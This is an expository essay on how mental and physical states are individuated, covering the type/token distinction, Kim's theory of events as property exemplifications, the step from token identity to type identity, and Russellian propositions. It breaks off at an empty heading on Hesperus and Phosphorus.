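# Type States and Token States: How Mental and Physical States Are Individuated

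## Types, tokens, states and Russellian propositions

Being in pain, believing that it is raining and wanting a drink are mental states. Philosophers of mind use "mental state" both for a condition that many people can be in and for one occurrence of that condition in one person. Much of the dispute over whether mental states are physical states depends on which of these somebody means. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are all in pain this morning, feel fine by lunch, and Ana and Ben are in pain again tonight. All three have been in one repeatable condition, which is a single type state. That condition has occurred five times, three in the morning and two at night, and each occurrence is a token state.

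The total of five depends on some choices. If Ana's pain had never lifted between breakfast and bedtime, most people would say she had one long pain, and the total would be four. If the type is toothache and Carla only had a headache, her morning pain doesn't count. So counting tokens requires some view of their individuation, which is what makes a token the one it is and distinct from others. How anyone finds this out is a different matter.

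### From words to pains

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the terms "type" and "token" in 1906 while discussing how people count words. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens*, a new entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes almost the whole passage. A printed page has about twenty occurrences of "the", and anyone estimating the length of a book counts them as twenty words. In another sense, English has only one word "the". Peirce called that one word a type and held that nobody could see it on a page or hear it spoken, because it is not a single thing or event. Each of the twenty printed marks is a token, which is in one place at any one time. He also wrote that types do not exist, but he used "exist" only for things that react with their surroundings.

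The papers that took up Peirce's idea in the 1930s were all about words. By the late 1950s philosophers had applied it to poems, and at about the same time U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart were arguing that sensations are brain processes. According to Liebesman, the debate over that theory adopted the type/token vocabulary only a little later. It did so by analogy with words, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* illustrates with a telegram reading "love and love and love". The telegram contains two word types but five word tokens, and a telegraph clerk would count the tokens.

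Many sentences about pain can only be about the type, and many others only about a token. "Pain is common after surgery" must be about the type, because no single episode of pain is common, whereas the pain in "Ana's pain woke her at three" is a token.

Liebesman has doubts about the analogy between mental states and words. He points out that "One type of word is on the page: 'the'" sounds wrong, because "the" is a word and not a type of word, while "One type of mental state is exemplified: pain" is stiff but acceptable. He takes this to raise the possibility that there are several related distinctions, and that the one for mental states is not the one for words, but he leaves the matter open. The oddness of a few English sentences is weak support for a metaphysical conclusion, but there are other differences. The word "the" seems to have originated with Middle English, and "doubt" was once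 spelled without its "b". By contrast, Liebesman remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Types and Tokens* that mental state types look more like things that never began and could not have been different in themselves.

The tokens also differ, which matters more here. A printed word is ink, and a reader can point at the ink before deciding which word it is. When Ana is in pain, we can point at Ana, but there is no agreed thing to point at as the pain itself. Liebesman allows that token mental states seem to be particulars, but notes that philosophers dispute whether they are concrete. So the analogy with words gives us a way to count states but doesn't help much in explaining what a token state is.

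### The person, the property, the state and the fact

Say that on some other day Ana is in pain at noon. There are at least four things to keep apart:

- Ana, the subject. She has a weight and a birthday, and she was around before the pain started.
- Being in pain, the property. Ben can have it too. For most purposes the type state simply is this property.
- Ana's being in pain at noon, the token state. Ben can have a pain very much like it, but his would be another token.
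- The fact that Ana is in pain at noon. Her pain is over by evening, but that she was in pain at noon will still be a fact next year.

Confusing a subject with its state makes physicalism look easier to establish than it is. Ana is a physical organism, but it does not follow that her being in pain is a physical state. Schneider (2011), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism Cannot Appeal to Token Identity*, warns against the same confusion, noting that a substance can have a property token but is not one. A subject is also distinct from its properties. One man may be both the professor of anatomy and the dean of the medical school, but being the professor and being the dean are different properties.

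The distinction between states and facts is more contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) distinguishes events from facts in a similar way. Caesar's death occurred in Rome in 44 BCE, but the fact that he died is not tied to a place or date. The same entry describes philosophers who bring events and facts much closer together, or treat them as one category. Marcus goes further in *Why There Are No Token States*, calling token states "a philosopher's fiction", and the grammar of state words gives his view some support.

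In ordinary speech, events happen, while people are in states. We can ask how long a climb up a mountain took and whether the climber reached the top, but it makes no sense to ask how long Anita's knowing the shortest way took or whether she completed it. Philosophers of mind often ignore this difference and call both "events".

### Russellian and Fregean propositions

A proposition is what somebody says or believes, as opposed to the sentence they use. An English speaker who says "Snow is white" and a German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiss" assert the same proposition. Many philosophers think propositions have constituents but disagree about what those constituents are.

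Take "Mark Twain was a famous American author". On the Russellian view, after Bertrand Russell, the proposition contains the man himself and the property of being a famous American author. On the Fregean view, after Gottlob Frege, it contains neither. It contains a way of thinking of the man and a way of thinking of the property, which Frege called senses. The difference shows up with "Samuel Clemens was a famous American author". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Propositions* imagines a student who has read *Huck Finn* but knows nothing of its author's life. She accepts the sentence about Twain and rejects the one about Clemens. For a Fregean she accepts one proposition and rejects another. For a Russellian there is the same man and the same property, hence only one proposition, and the student's mistake needs some other explanation. (Russell himself, from about 1905 to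 1912, thought people could grasp such propositions only about their own sense data and about universals. His present-day followers let in authors and mountains.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) gives the notation that Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames use, in which a proposition is a tuple, an ordered list. "Scott runs" expresses

⟨⟨o⟩, R⟩

where o is Scott and R is the property of running. "Scott saw Nathan" expresses ⟨⟨o, o′⟩, S⟩, with Nathan as o′ and the relation of seeing as S. Swap the two men and the result is a different proposition, that Nathan saw Scott.

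Some philosophers identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "Bachelors are unmarried" and "Brothers are male siblings" are both true in every possible world, so on that account they express the same proposition. Russellians count two propositions because the constituents differ. Their account is therefore more fine-grained than the possible-worlds account, meaning that it distinguishes more propositions, but more coarse-grained than Frege's.

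A token state can be treated the same way. Ana's being in pain at noon involves an object, a property and a time, and on the view that Jaegwon Kim made standard, those three items determine which state it is. But the state exists only if Ana is in pain at noon, whereas the proposition that she is in pain at noon exists either way and is false if she is not.

States are compared here with Russell's propositions rather than Frege's because Fregean propositions differ whenever the ways of thinking differ. Ana thinks of her condition as pain, and a neurologist may think of it as activity in the somatosensory cortex. There are therefore two Fregean propositions, and no discovery about the brain could show that they are one. Whether there are also two properties is a further question. The early identity theorists relied on this distinction between ways of thinking and properties. Place observed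 that "lightning" and "motion of electric charges" differ in meaning, even though lightning is an electric discharge.

### Type identity and token identity

The claim that mental states are physical states can now take two exact forms, which Gozzano and Hill, in *New Perspectives on Type Identity*, set side by side:

- Type identity: for every mental property M there is a physical property P such that M = P.
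- Token identity: for every token mental state m there is a token physical state p such that m = p.

For the five pains at the start, type identity requires that being in pain be a single physical property, which Ana, Ben and Carla all had. Token identity requires only that each of the five pains be a physical occurrence. The five need not share any interesting physical property.

It matters that "token" here covers states as well as people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) formulates token physicalism as a thesis about every particular, whether an object, event or process, and notes that a property dualist can accept it. Property dualists hold that human beings are physical things with some wholly non-physical psychological properties. This leaves open whether Ana's *having* one of those properties is itself physical. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, describes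 a dualism on which psychological and physical predicates both apply to organisms, but an organism's satisfying a psychological predicate is in no sense a physical event. That position contradicts token identity as stated above. So whether a property dualist can accept token physicalism depends on whether havings of properties count as particulars.

Type identity entails token identity, assuming that every token state is an occurrence of some property. Ana's being in pain at noon, for example, is a token mental state and an occurrence of being in pain. If type identity is true, being in pain is some physical property P. Her being in pain at noon is then an occurrence of P, and an occurrence of a physical property is a token physical state. The argument doesn't depend on Ana or on pain, so it applies to every token mental state. Fodor draws the same conclusion from the same assumption.

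Fodor denies that token identity entails type identity. The identity of two events, he writes, "presumably" does not guarantee the identity of the properties whose occurrence makes them up. That qualification matters because many philosophers came to want token identity without type identity. Their reason was multiple realizability, the possibility that physically very different creatures share a mental property. Hilary Putnam's example in the 1960s was the octopus, which he thought certainly feels pain even though its brain is radically unlike a mammal's. Fodor added that even a single nervous system might reach one psychological end by a variety of neurological means. He called this entirely possible, not established, and wrote in 1974 that firm data supported only the grossest correspondences between psychological and neurological types.

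According to Schneider, philosophers then turned to token identity as the more plausible thesis that was still physicalist. It allows Ana's pain to be one sort of physical occurrence and the octopus's another. But Gozzano and Hill report renewed interest in type identity, which they think is the more interesting thesis because it does much more to unify theories of the mind.

### What identity requires

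All of these theses use "is" in the strict sense in which the professor is the dean: there is one thing, not two things that go together. Identity in this sense obeys a principle called the indiscernibility of identicals. When x and y are identical, x has no property that y lacks, and y has none that x lacks:

x = y → for every property F, x has F if and only if y has F.

The principle is usually applied in reverse. If x has a property that y lacks, then x and y are two things. The principle does not let us infer that x and y are identical from a long list of properties they share.

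Smart accepted that if a sensation is a brain process, and that process is between his ears and (to oversimplify greatly) straight or circular, then the sensation is too. It does not seem so to the person who has it, but that alone is not a counterexample. Similarly, a visitor may know that the professor hiccups in lectures without knowing that the dean does, even though the professor is the dean.

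Being in pain is a property of Ana. Her token state is not itself in pain, just as the experience of a green after-image is not itself green. The state is Ana's having the property of being in pain, which is the state's constitutive property. The state also has properties of its own, such as lasting an hour or waking her up. Gozzano and Hill formulate type identity in terms of *being a pain*, which is a property of the state, rather than *being in pain*. Anyone who uses the indiscernibility of identicals to argue that a mental state and a physical state are distinct must find a difference in the properties of the states themselves.

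Suppose a neurologist points to a scan and says that this activity in Ana's cortex is her pain. The pain and the activity occur in the same person at the same time. In arguing from types to tokens, Fodor relied on the condition that events are identical when the same individual has the same property at the same time. If this condition is sufficient but not necessary, Ana's pain and the cortical activity could still be one state, even though being in pain and having such activity are two properties. If it is also necessary, token identity implies type identity, at least for every mental property that anything actually has, and the octopus is a problem again. What must match, besides the person and the time, for this mental state and that physical state to be one?

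## The view that a state is an object having a property at a time

Jaegwon Kim answers that the property must match as well. Ana's pain is the activity in her cortex only if being in pain and having that activity are the same property. Kim said this about the mind before he had a general theory of events. In *On the psycho-physical identity theory*, Kim (1966) held that whether Socrates' being in pain is his being in a certain brain state depends on whether those two properties are the same.

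Over the next ten years Kim worked out the theory behind this remark, and his main interest moved to causation and explanation. *Causation, nomic subsumption, and the concept of event* (1973) begins with the four relations that David Hume found in causation: constant conjunction, closeness in space and time, the cause coming before the effect, and necessary connection. Kim asked what sort of thing could stand in these relations. In *Events as Property Exemplifications* (1976), the best-known statement of his theory, he grants that "event" ordinarily suggests a change, and that most changes consist in a substance (such as a table, an atom, a living creature or a bit of bronze) gaining or losing a property. But he also uses "event" for states and conditions, so Ana's being in pain at noon counts as an event even if the pain has been steady all morning.

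### The two conditions

Kim writes [x, P, t] for x's having the property P at t, where t can be a moment or a period. He sets two conditions.

**Existence condition:** [x, P, t] exists if and only if x has P at t.

**Identity condition:** [x, P, t] = [y, Q, t′] if and only if x = y, P = Q and t = t′.

The state [Ana, being in pain, noon] exists if and only if Ana is in pain at noon. Ben's pain at noon is a different state because the object differs, Ana's pain at midnight because the time differs, and Ana's itch at noon because the property differs. Describing the same object differently doesn't change the state. In *Three theories of events*, Wierenga (1974) gives the example of Socrates' drinking hemlock, which is the same event as Xanthippe's husband's drinking hemlock.

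Baron-Schmitt (2020) points out in *Doing*, a doctoral dissertation at MIT, that Kim also assumes that every event is some object's having some property at some time. Without this assumption, the two conditions would be true of events that have this structure but would not cover any others.

Kim also restricts which properties P can be. He rules out tautological and evaluative properties, and "concocted" ones such as being fifty miles east of a burning barn. Wierenga complains that exclusions like these give no precise rule. In 1976 Kim suggested choosing the properties that figure in the regularities and explanations of a theory, which could be physics or just our common-sense view of middle-sized objects. This is still only a rough guide, but pain seems safe to include.

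A bigger gap is that Kim gives no criterion for when property P is the same as property Q. The philosopher Myles Brand objected that we therefore can't tell when events are identical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* argues that this objection is excessive, because many other philosophical problems, including the mind-body problem, also need such a criterion, and a theory of events shouldn't have to solve them all. This is a fair defence of Kim's theory as a general account of events, but it is less help to anyone who hoped to apply the theory to the mind-body problem.

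### States with more than one object

Many states and events involve two or more objects. Shoemaker (1980), borrowing Kim's terms, describes a man who takes a penicillin pill and breaks out in a rash. The cause has two constituent objects, the man and the pill, and its constituent property is the relation of taking. The rash has only one constituent object, the man.

Now suppose that Ana fears Ben at noon. Her state is

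[(Ana, Ben), fearing, noon]

and Ben's fearing Ana, if he does, is

[(Ben, Ana), fearing, noon].

Both involve the same people, relation and time, but the order of the people differs, so these are two states. Either could exist without the other. In general, if Pⁿ is an n-place relation, the state [(x₁, …, xₙ), Pⁿ, t] exists if and only if x₁, …, xₙ, in that order, stand in Pⁿ at t.

But what about Ben's being feared by Ana? That looks like [(Ben, Ana), being feared by, noon], with a different order and a different relation from Ana's fearing Ben. Hardly anyone would want to count it as an extra state. Kim agreed about the parallel case of stabbing and being stabbed by, and Wierenga sets out how he changed the identity condition to deal with it. For two objects it becomes:

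[(x, y), R, t] = [(u, v), Q, t′] if and only if t = t′ and either

- (x, y) = (u, v) and R = Q, or
- (x, y) = (v, u) and R is the converse of Q.

"Being feared by" is the converse of "fearing", so Ana's fearing Ben and Ben's being feared by Ana count as one state. With n objects, there are n! ways to order them, and each has its own converse. Two states are identical if we can get one from the other by reordering the objects and replacing the relation with the matching converse.

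Kim rules out a different sort of duplicate by banning "mixed universals", properties that involve a particular thing, such as fearing Ben. So there is no additional state [Ana, fearing Ben, noon] in which Ana is the only object.

Wierenga objected to Kim's account of converse relations. Kim describes the converse of R as *the* relation that holds of the reordered objects whenever R holds of the originals, but there may be several such relations. With only one object, reordering does nothing, so the converse of a property should be the property itself. Suppose, though, that the species with hearts are exactly the species with kidneys. Then belonging to a species with hearts and belonging to a species with kidneys both fit Kim's description of the converse of the first. Requiring the properties to go together in every possible world doesn't help, because being an equiangular triangle and being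 an equilateral triangle do that, and Wierenga takes these to be two properties. Kim said that he had offered only an informal explanation and preferred not to take sides on the matter. Still, even the step from "fears" to "is feared by" relies on some view about when properties are the same.

### Constitutive properties and types

The constitutive property of Ana's state is being in pain, which Ana has and the state doesn't. Kim distinguishes constitutive properties from the properties an event itself has. Brutus's stabbing Caesar, for example, has the properties of occurring in Rome, being intentional and causing Calpurnia grief. A state has exactly one constitutive property, but it can itself have any number of properties.

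Kim uses this view to explain types. He distinguishes "generic states", such as pain, itch and the belief that a stitch in time saves nine, from their concrete, dated instantiations. The generic state is the constitutive property, so being in pain is the type state, and [Ana, being in pain, noon] and [Ben, being in pain, midnight] are tokens of it.

This view can give odd counts of states. Wierenga imagines a man with a pain in each foot. On Kim's account, the man is in three states: having a pain, having a pain in his right foot and having a pain in his left foot. Kim can't say that the last two are tokens of the type pain, as we might like to, because their constitutive properties are more specific than pain and, on his account, no state is a token of more than one type.

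The view can also yield too few tokens. If Ana has a toothache and a sore ankle at noon, there is only one [Ana, being in pain, noon], because the object, property and time are the same. Baron-Schmitt makes this point about a man who commits several murders at midnight, since there is only one triple of the man, murdering someone, and midnight. Kim can count two pains for Ana by using the more specific properties of having a toothache and having a sore ankle, but they are then tokens of two types.

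### The tuple is not the state

Ana's pain can't simply be the ordered list ⟨Ana, being in pain, noon⟩, because a list exists as long as its members do. Ana exists, being in pain is a property that people have, and noon comes whether or not she is in pain. So the list exists even on days when Ana feels fine and there is no pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with the example of Oedipus' marrying Jocasta. Oedipus, the property and the time could all have existed without the wedding.

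Kim therefore treats the tuple as a representation of the state. His square brackets abbreviate a description, "x's having P at t", and the existence condition determines when something fits that description. Baron-Schmitt describes this as a one-to-one partial function from triples to events. It is partial because many triples have no event, and one-to-one because no event has two triples and no triple has two events. In *Events, Processes, and Properties*, Rossi summarises the theory as treating events as concrete particulars that happen once and have a location, and a tuple doesn't seem to be that kind of thing.

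Some philosophers loosely call Kim's events ordered triples. This hardly matters for questions of identity, since triples are the same under exactly the conditions Kim gives for events (leaving aside his special treatment of converses), but it does matter for questions of existence. If the state isn't the triple, we also still need to say what it is. Kim calls it a "property exemplification", which Jonathan Bennett, his most persistent critic, takes to mean a property instance, or trope, such as Ana's pain as distinct from pain in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that others reject this reading, and that "exemplification" suggests a universal that many things share.

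### From token identity to property identity

The two conditions have a large consequence for the identity theory. Suppose that token identity is true.

1. Let m be any token mental state. It consists in someone's having a mental property at a time, so m = [x, M, t].
2. By token identity, m is some token physical state, p.
3. That state consists in something's having a physical property at a time, so p = [y, P, t′].
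4. Therefore [x, M, t] = [y, P, t′].
5. By the identity condition, x = y, M = P and t = t′.
6. So M is a physical property. Since m could have been any token mental state, every mental property that anyone ever has is a physical property.

This is type identity, except that it doesn't cover mental properties that nobody ever has. The exception will satisfy few people who wanted to avoid type identity.

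Suppose Ana's pain is her having physical property P₁, and an octopus's pain is its having P₂. By the argument above, being in pain is identical to both P₁ and P₂, so P₁ and P₂ are the same property. If the two creatures have nothing physical in common that could be the pain, then at least one of the pains isn't a physical state in Kim's sense. Token identity was appealing because it let each pain be a different sort of physical occurrence, but on Kim's account it doesn't allow this.

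Fred Feldman in 1980 and Helen Steward in 1997 both argued in this way that token identity implies type identity. According to Steward, whose diagnosis Baron-Schmitt discusses, a mental event could turn out to be physical only if it had what Steward calls a secret life, with more to it than our way of identifying it reveals. Kim's events have no secret life, because anything we could discover about what [Ana, being in pain, noon] is would be a discovery about Ana, being in pain or noon. Baron-Schmitt accepts the diagnosis but thinks the problem isn't specifically about what we can find out, because a Kimian mental event can't be physical unless the mental property is.

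If we keep the identity condition, the step to resist is step 3, which assumes that a physical state is one whose *constitutive* property is physical. We might instead call a state physical because of other properties it has, such as being located in a body or making a cup fall. Then Ana's pain could be a physical state even though being in pain is not a physical property. But this makes token identity a very weak claim, since a dualist who thinks that non-physical pains occur in people and cause them to drop things could accept it.

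So anyone who wants a substantial token identity without type identity has to reject some part of Kim's account of states. The most famous way to do this is to adopt Donald Davidson's rival account, on which events have no constitutive property. Rejecting part of Kim's account is more attractive if there are independent reasons to think it is wrong.

### Stabbings, killings and strolls

The most common objection to Kim's view is that it implies too many events. Brutus killed Caesar by stabbing him. Stabbing and killing are different relations, since people can survive stabbings and can be killed in other ways. So by the identity condition, Brutus's stabbing Caesar and his killing Caesar are two events, though most people would say that Brutus did one thing.

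Kim didn't find the result absurd. He pointed out in 1966 that explaining why Brutus stabbed Caesar is not the same as explaining why he killed him. Davidson replied that this is plausible because not all stabbings are killings. But that doesn't show that this particular stabbing wasn't a killing, and it was one because Caesar died of it.

Some other examples support Kim's view better. Davidson himself used the example of a metal ball that rotates and heats up at the same time. The heating warms the air around the ball and the rotation doesn't, so they appear to be two events with the same object and time. Socrates' death and Xanthippe's becoming a widow are sometimes offered as well, but they have different objects, so they don't show that a difference in property is enough to make two events. The ball example shows that a difference in property sometimes goes with a difference in event,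 but Kim's view requires that it always does.

Bennett (1991), in *Précis of Events and their Names and reply to reviewers*, argues that this view counts too many events. Suppose that a man assaults a woman once, by kicking her, and never kicks or assaults her at any other time. Then there was exactly one kick and exactly one assault. If someone asks whether the kick was a joke, the right answer is that it was an assault. Since there was only one assault, the kick was that assault. Bennett understands Kim to reply that there are two events, each of them both a kick and an assault, but that being a kick is constitutive of only one and being an assault only of the other. This lets Kim say that the kick was an assault, but it implies that there were two kicks and two assaults, when there should be one of each.

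The counting argument is very strong for kicks, which we count all the time. It is weaker for mental states, because we have no agreed count of them in ordinary speech. If Ana is in pain and her cortex is active at noon, nobody can readily say how many states she is in.

Bennett (2002), in *What Events Are*, treats events as property exemplifications but thinks that Kim misunderstands their names. "The book on the table" leaves out most of what is true of the book, and "the kick he gave her" leaves out most of what is true of the kick. Bennett says that the kick is an instance of a rich property, something like kicking hard with the right foot as an assault. The assault is also an instance of a rich property, and once all the details are filled in, it is the same property.

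This would also block the argument from token identity to type identity. Suppose that "Ana's pain" and "the activity in Ana's cortex" both name her having some rich property R, which includes both being in pain and the cortical activity. The identity condition then yields only R = R. Being in pain and having the activity could be different parts of R, and it would be a mistake to put M alone in the brackets, as step 1 does. But we would need to know what R includes, and Bennett concedes that our concept of an event is indeterminate here, so some questions of identity have no unique answer.

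Kim himself was more worried about adverbs. Sebastian strolls leisurely through Bologna. If strolling and strolling leisurely are two properties, then his stroll and his leisurely stroll are two events. Kim admitted that separating these is less plausible than separating the stabbing from the killing, and he gave two replies.

Kim's preferred reply is that the events are different but not entirely distinct, because the leisurely stroll *includes* the stroll. He compares them to a table and its top, which are two things although there is only one table. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a table has parts that its top lacks, whereas the leisurely stroll takes up exactly the same places and times as the stroll. Kim declined to define inclusion, saying that a general definition gets complicated "without being philosophically interesting". His reply therefore depends on the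 comparison with the table, which isn't a good one.

The fallback is that there is one event, the stroll, and being leisurely is a property of that event, not part of its constitutive property. Kim was reluctant to say this because we may want to explain why Sebastian strolled leisurely, and we would then be explaining why an event had a certain property, not why an event occurred. Baron-Schmitt gives a similar example about causes. A colleague shouts at Agatha, who has been working on her temper, and she answers politely. The shout caused her to reply, but it didn't cause her to reply politely. Kim can say that the shout caused the reply but not the polite reply, because he counts them as two events. This difference is harder to state if there is only one event.

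Gozzano, in *Kim on Events*, defends the fallback. If a bolt gives way suddenly and a bridge collapses as a result, Gozzano represents the bolt's giving way as ⟨B, G, t⟩ and its giving way suddenly as S⟨B, G, t⟩, where S is a property of the whole event. On this account there is only one event, and "the bolt gave way" follows by ordinary logic from "the bolt gave way suddenly". Calling the event sudden contrasts it with others of its kind, just as one crossing of the English Channel can be fast for a swim but slow for a crossing.

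Gozzano then addresses Kim's worry that the bridge may have collapsed because the bolt gave way *suddenly*, not just because it gave way. He proposes that we must keep the S in causal statements. This gets the right answer, but S⟨B, G, t⟩ isn't the name of an event. By Gozzano's own account, it works like a sentence that describes an event as sudden. So the cause now seems to be the fact that the event was sudden, whereas Kim wanted causes to be events.

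Even if the fallback works for adverbs, so that Ana's being in pain and her being in severe pain are one state which happens to be severe, it doesn't help with token identity. "Having cortical activity" doesn't modify "being in pain" as an adverb would, so the argument from token identity to property identity still applies.

### Events or facts?

Bennett thinks that Kim's view seemed plausible only because Kim was really talking about facts. His evidence is grammatical, and he credits it to the linguist and philosopher Zeno Vendler. In "Quisling's betrayal of Norway", the word "betrayal" is fully a noun. It can take adjectives, a plural, and "a" or "the". In "Quisling's betraying Norway", "betraying" still behaves like a verb. It can take adverbs ("suddenly betraying Norway"), tenses ("having betrayed Norway") and "not". Vendler called the noun-like phrases perfect nominals and the verb-like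 ones imperfect nominals. He and Bennett hold that perfect nominals name events and imperfect nominals name facts.

One of Bennett's tests is to replace an imperfect nominal with a "that" clause. "His shouting at her surprised me, but not his answering her" means the same as "It surprised me that he shouted at her, but not that he answered her". That he shouted at her and that he answered her are plainly two facts, but it doesn't follow that his shout and his answer were two events.

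In the exchange over Caesar, Kim wrote of "Brutus's killing Caesar" and "Brutus's stabbing Caesar", and Davidson replied about "Brutus's stabbing *of* Caesar". When Kim later reported the disagreement, he again used the phrases without "of". On Bennett's reading, both were saying true things, Kim about facts and Davidson about events, but neither noticed the difference.

As further evidence, Baron-Schmitt points out that Kim's identity condition matches a standard one for structured propositions, and that Kim sometimes speaks of "merely possible events", whose objects never have the relevant property. Something that can exist without happening sounds like a false proposition. And if Kim's events were ordinary events, it should be possible to say which one "Quisling's betrayal of Norway" names. Kim's theory offers no straightforward way to decide whether the constitutive property is betraying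 Norway, betraying his homeland or betraying Norway suddenly.

Kim conceded part of this. In 1969 he allowed that his events are "factlike", and he was open about using "event" as a blanket term. But he still held that they are concrete and have locations, unlike facts as they are usually understood. Hendrickson's *Towards a More Plausible Exemplification Theory of Events* (2006) examines the charge in detail and defends a modified version of Kim's account meant to distinguish events from facts. Some philosophers also dispute the claim that imperfect nominals name facts.

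Baron-Schmitt doubts that Kim's states can cause anything if they are facts, because causes push things around and melt them, and propositions don't. Bennett sees less of a problem. He says that objects such as elbows and particles do the pushing, and that a causal statement can relate facts without implying that the facts push anything.

Even if Bennett is right about the grammar, the argument from token identity to property identity works for facts as well, because the fact that Ana is in pain is the fact that she has a certain cortical activity only if the two properties are the same. The grammar might show that a token identity theorist should be talking about something else, perhaps what we name with "Ana's pain" and not with "Ana's being in pain".

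### Could the state have had another subject or time?

Jones gives a speech that goes on too long. We might say it would have been better if it had been shorter. Wierenga objected in 1974 that Kim can't say this. On Kim's view, if Jones had stopped earlier, the time would have been different, so he would have given a different speech, and the one he actually gave wouldn't have existed.

Wierenga considers a reply on Kim's behalf. We could name people by their parents and their time of birth, and say that people are the same if and only if all three match. This wouldn't imply that nobody could have been born a minute later. Wierenga rejects the comparison because Kim says that events are complexes that consist in an object's having a property at a time, not just that we can name them by their constituents. Wierenga adds that he may be reading too much into Kim's theory.

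Two years later Kim made clear that he didn't accept this consequence. He wrote that Sebastian's stroll could have occurred a little earlier or later than it did. The identity condition specifies when events are the same, but it need not specify which features an event had to have. Even if physical objects are identical whenever they coincide completely in space and time, a table could still have been in another room.

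The existence condition, that [Ana, being in pain, noon] exists if and only if Ana is in pain at noon, is necessarily true as long as we apply the description afresh to each possible situation. It doesn't follow that the state that actually fits the description could only have occurred at noon. Ana's pain might have started ten minutes later and still have been the same pain.

Kim was stricter about subjects. On his view, if Mario had gone for a stroll that night instead of Sebastian, Mario's stroll would have been a different event from Sebastian's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, as a counterexample, that the same changing of the guard could have taken place with a different guard. This is somewhat plausible for a ceremony with many participants and an official schedule, but much less so for pain. If Ben had been in pain at noon instead of Ana, it is hard to see what would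 make his pain the one she actually had.

Kim was willing to let the property vary in cases like the leisurely stroll, which might have been brisk. It is much harder to say whether Ana's pain could have existed without being a pain, and we can't tell from the two conditions.

### One event with many triples

Baron-Schmitt keeps Kim's triples but drops the rule that each event has only one. Ben's loud shout at noon corresponds to ⟨Ben, shouting, noon⟩, ⟨Ben, shouting loudly, noon⟩ and many others. Events are identical if and only if they correspond to all the same triples. Token physicalism is then the claim that every event that corresponds to a triple with a mental property also corresponds to one with physical things and a physical property. The two properties can differ, so type identity doesn't follow.

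Baron-Schmitt concedes that this identity criterion settles little by itself. If every event had just one triple, events would be as fine-grained as Kim's. If events shared all their triples whenever they shared a place and time, the ball's rotation would be the same event as its heating. So he adds principles about which triples belong to the same event. For example, an event that is a guzzling of milk is also a drinking of it, but no guzzling is also a sipping, even if someone does both at once through opposite corners of the mouth.

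None of these principles determines whether a pain has a neural triple, and Baron-Schmitt deliberately leaves that open as a partly empirical question in the philosophy of mind. His theory is also about things that people do, such as shouting and drinking, and being in pain isn't something that Ana does. He thinks his account of the more and less specific can be extended to token states, "assuming that there are such entities".

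## What Russellian propositions can and cannot settle about states

Kim's triples have the same ingredients as Russellian propositions, so we could try using the propositions themselves to individuate token states. On Russell's own view in 1903, according to *Russell on Propositions*, such propositions exist whether or not anyone thinks of them. Ana's being in pain at noon would then go with the proposition

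⟨⟨Ana, noon⟩, being in pain⟩

which treats being in pain as a relation between a person and a time. The rule would be that token states are identical if and only if their propositions have the same constituents in the same order.

The rule should cover only propositions that simply ascribe a property or relation to objects. If Ben feels fine at noon, it is true that he isn't in pain then. In the notation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Salmon and Soames, this proposition is ⟨NEG, ⟨⟨Ben, noon⟩, being in pain⟩⟩, where NEG is the function for negation. But few people would count Ben's not being in pain as another state he is in, let alone his being either in pain or seven feet tall.

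With that restriction, the rule has a lot going for it. Like Kim's identity condition, it ignores how anyone describes the state, and it distinguishes Ana's fearing Ben from Ben's fearing Ana. (It also needs Kim's proviso about converses.)

Propositions understood as sets of possible worlds would individuate states less well. Suppose a dualist thinks that pain and a certain kind of brain activity necessarily occur together but are distinct. The proposition that Ana is in pain would then be true in exactly the same worlds as the proposition that she has the activity, so individuating states by sets of worlds would make this dualist wrong by definition. The Russellian rule leaves the dispute open. Ana's pain and the activity in her cortex get propositions of the same form, ⟨⟨Ana, noon⟩, M⟩ and ⟨⟨Ana, noon⟩, P⟩, and the question is whether M is P. The rule can't settle this because, like Kim's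 identity condition, it takes the identity of properties as given.

### What Ana believes and her believing it

Beliefs are more complicated than pains because a proposition comes in twice. Suppose Ana believes at noon that Venus is bright. What she believes is

⟨⟨Venus⟩, being bright⟩

and her believing it is a state with a longer proposition of its own:

⟨⟨Ana, ⟨⟨Venus⟩, being bright⟩, noon⟩, believing⟩

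The short proposition is the content of Ana's belief. The long one, which has the short one as a constituent, individuates her state of believing. One can be true while the other is false. If Venus had gone dark this morning, the content would be false, but Ana could be in the same state. If she had changed her mind at eleven, the long proposition would be false and there would be no such state, though Venus would still be bright. Ben can believe the same content as Ana, but his believing it is a different state, because the long proposition for his state contains Ben. A pain has a proposition that individuates it even if, as many people think, it has no content.

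David (2002), in *Content Essentialism*, distinguishes three uses of the word "belief": for a proposition, for a type state and for a token state. These uses are easy to confuse. He asks whether beliefs have their contents essentially, and the answer depends on which use is meant. The type state of believing that Venus is bright is a complex property made up of the believing relation and a proposition. With a different proposition, it would be a different type, so it presumably has its content essentially.

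It is less clear whether the token state Ana is in at noon could have been a belief that Mars is bright. David describes a picture on which it could. Suppose that believing something involves standing in a certain relation to a sentence in your head. The inner sentence "Snow is white" means that snow is white, but, like a sentence on paper, it could have meant that flies are mammals. You could then have been in the same inner state with a different content. David compares token beliefs to husbands. Necessarily, any husband of Mary's is married to Mary, but no man who is her husband had to marry her. Likewise, necessarily, any belief that Venus is bright has that content, but it doesn't follow that the token which is in fact such a belief had to have it.

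David thinks of tokens as concrete things with no logical structure, which is closer to Davidson's view than to Kim's. He suggests that token physicalists who share this conception should deny that beliefs have their contents essentially, because it is hard to see how an electrochemical configuration of the brain could have a propositional content essentially. Tyler Burge argued in the opposite direction. What someone believes can change if their society uses words differently, even if their brain stays the same. So if a token belief has its content essentially, it isn't a brain state. Burge thought our ordinary ways of individuating beliefs supported the view that beliefs do have their contents essentially.

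David replies that when we say two people have the same belief, we nearly always mean the proposition they believe, and almost never tokens. This seems right, and it removes some of the support for the Russellian rule. That beliefs are the same when their propositions are the same is obvious only if "beliefs" means what people believe. It is a separate question whether one person's believing one thing is the same token state as her believing another.

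### Hesperus and Phosphorus

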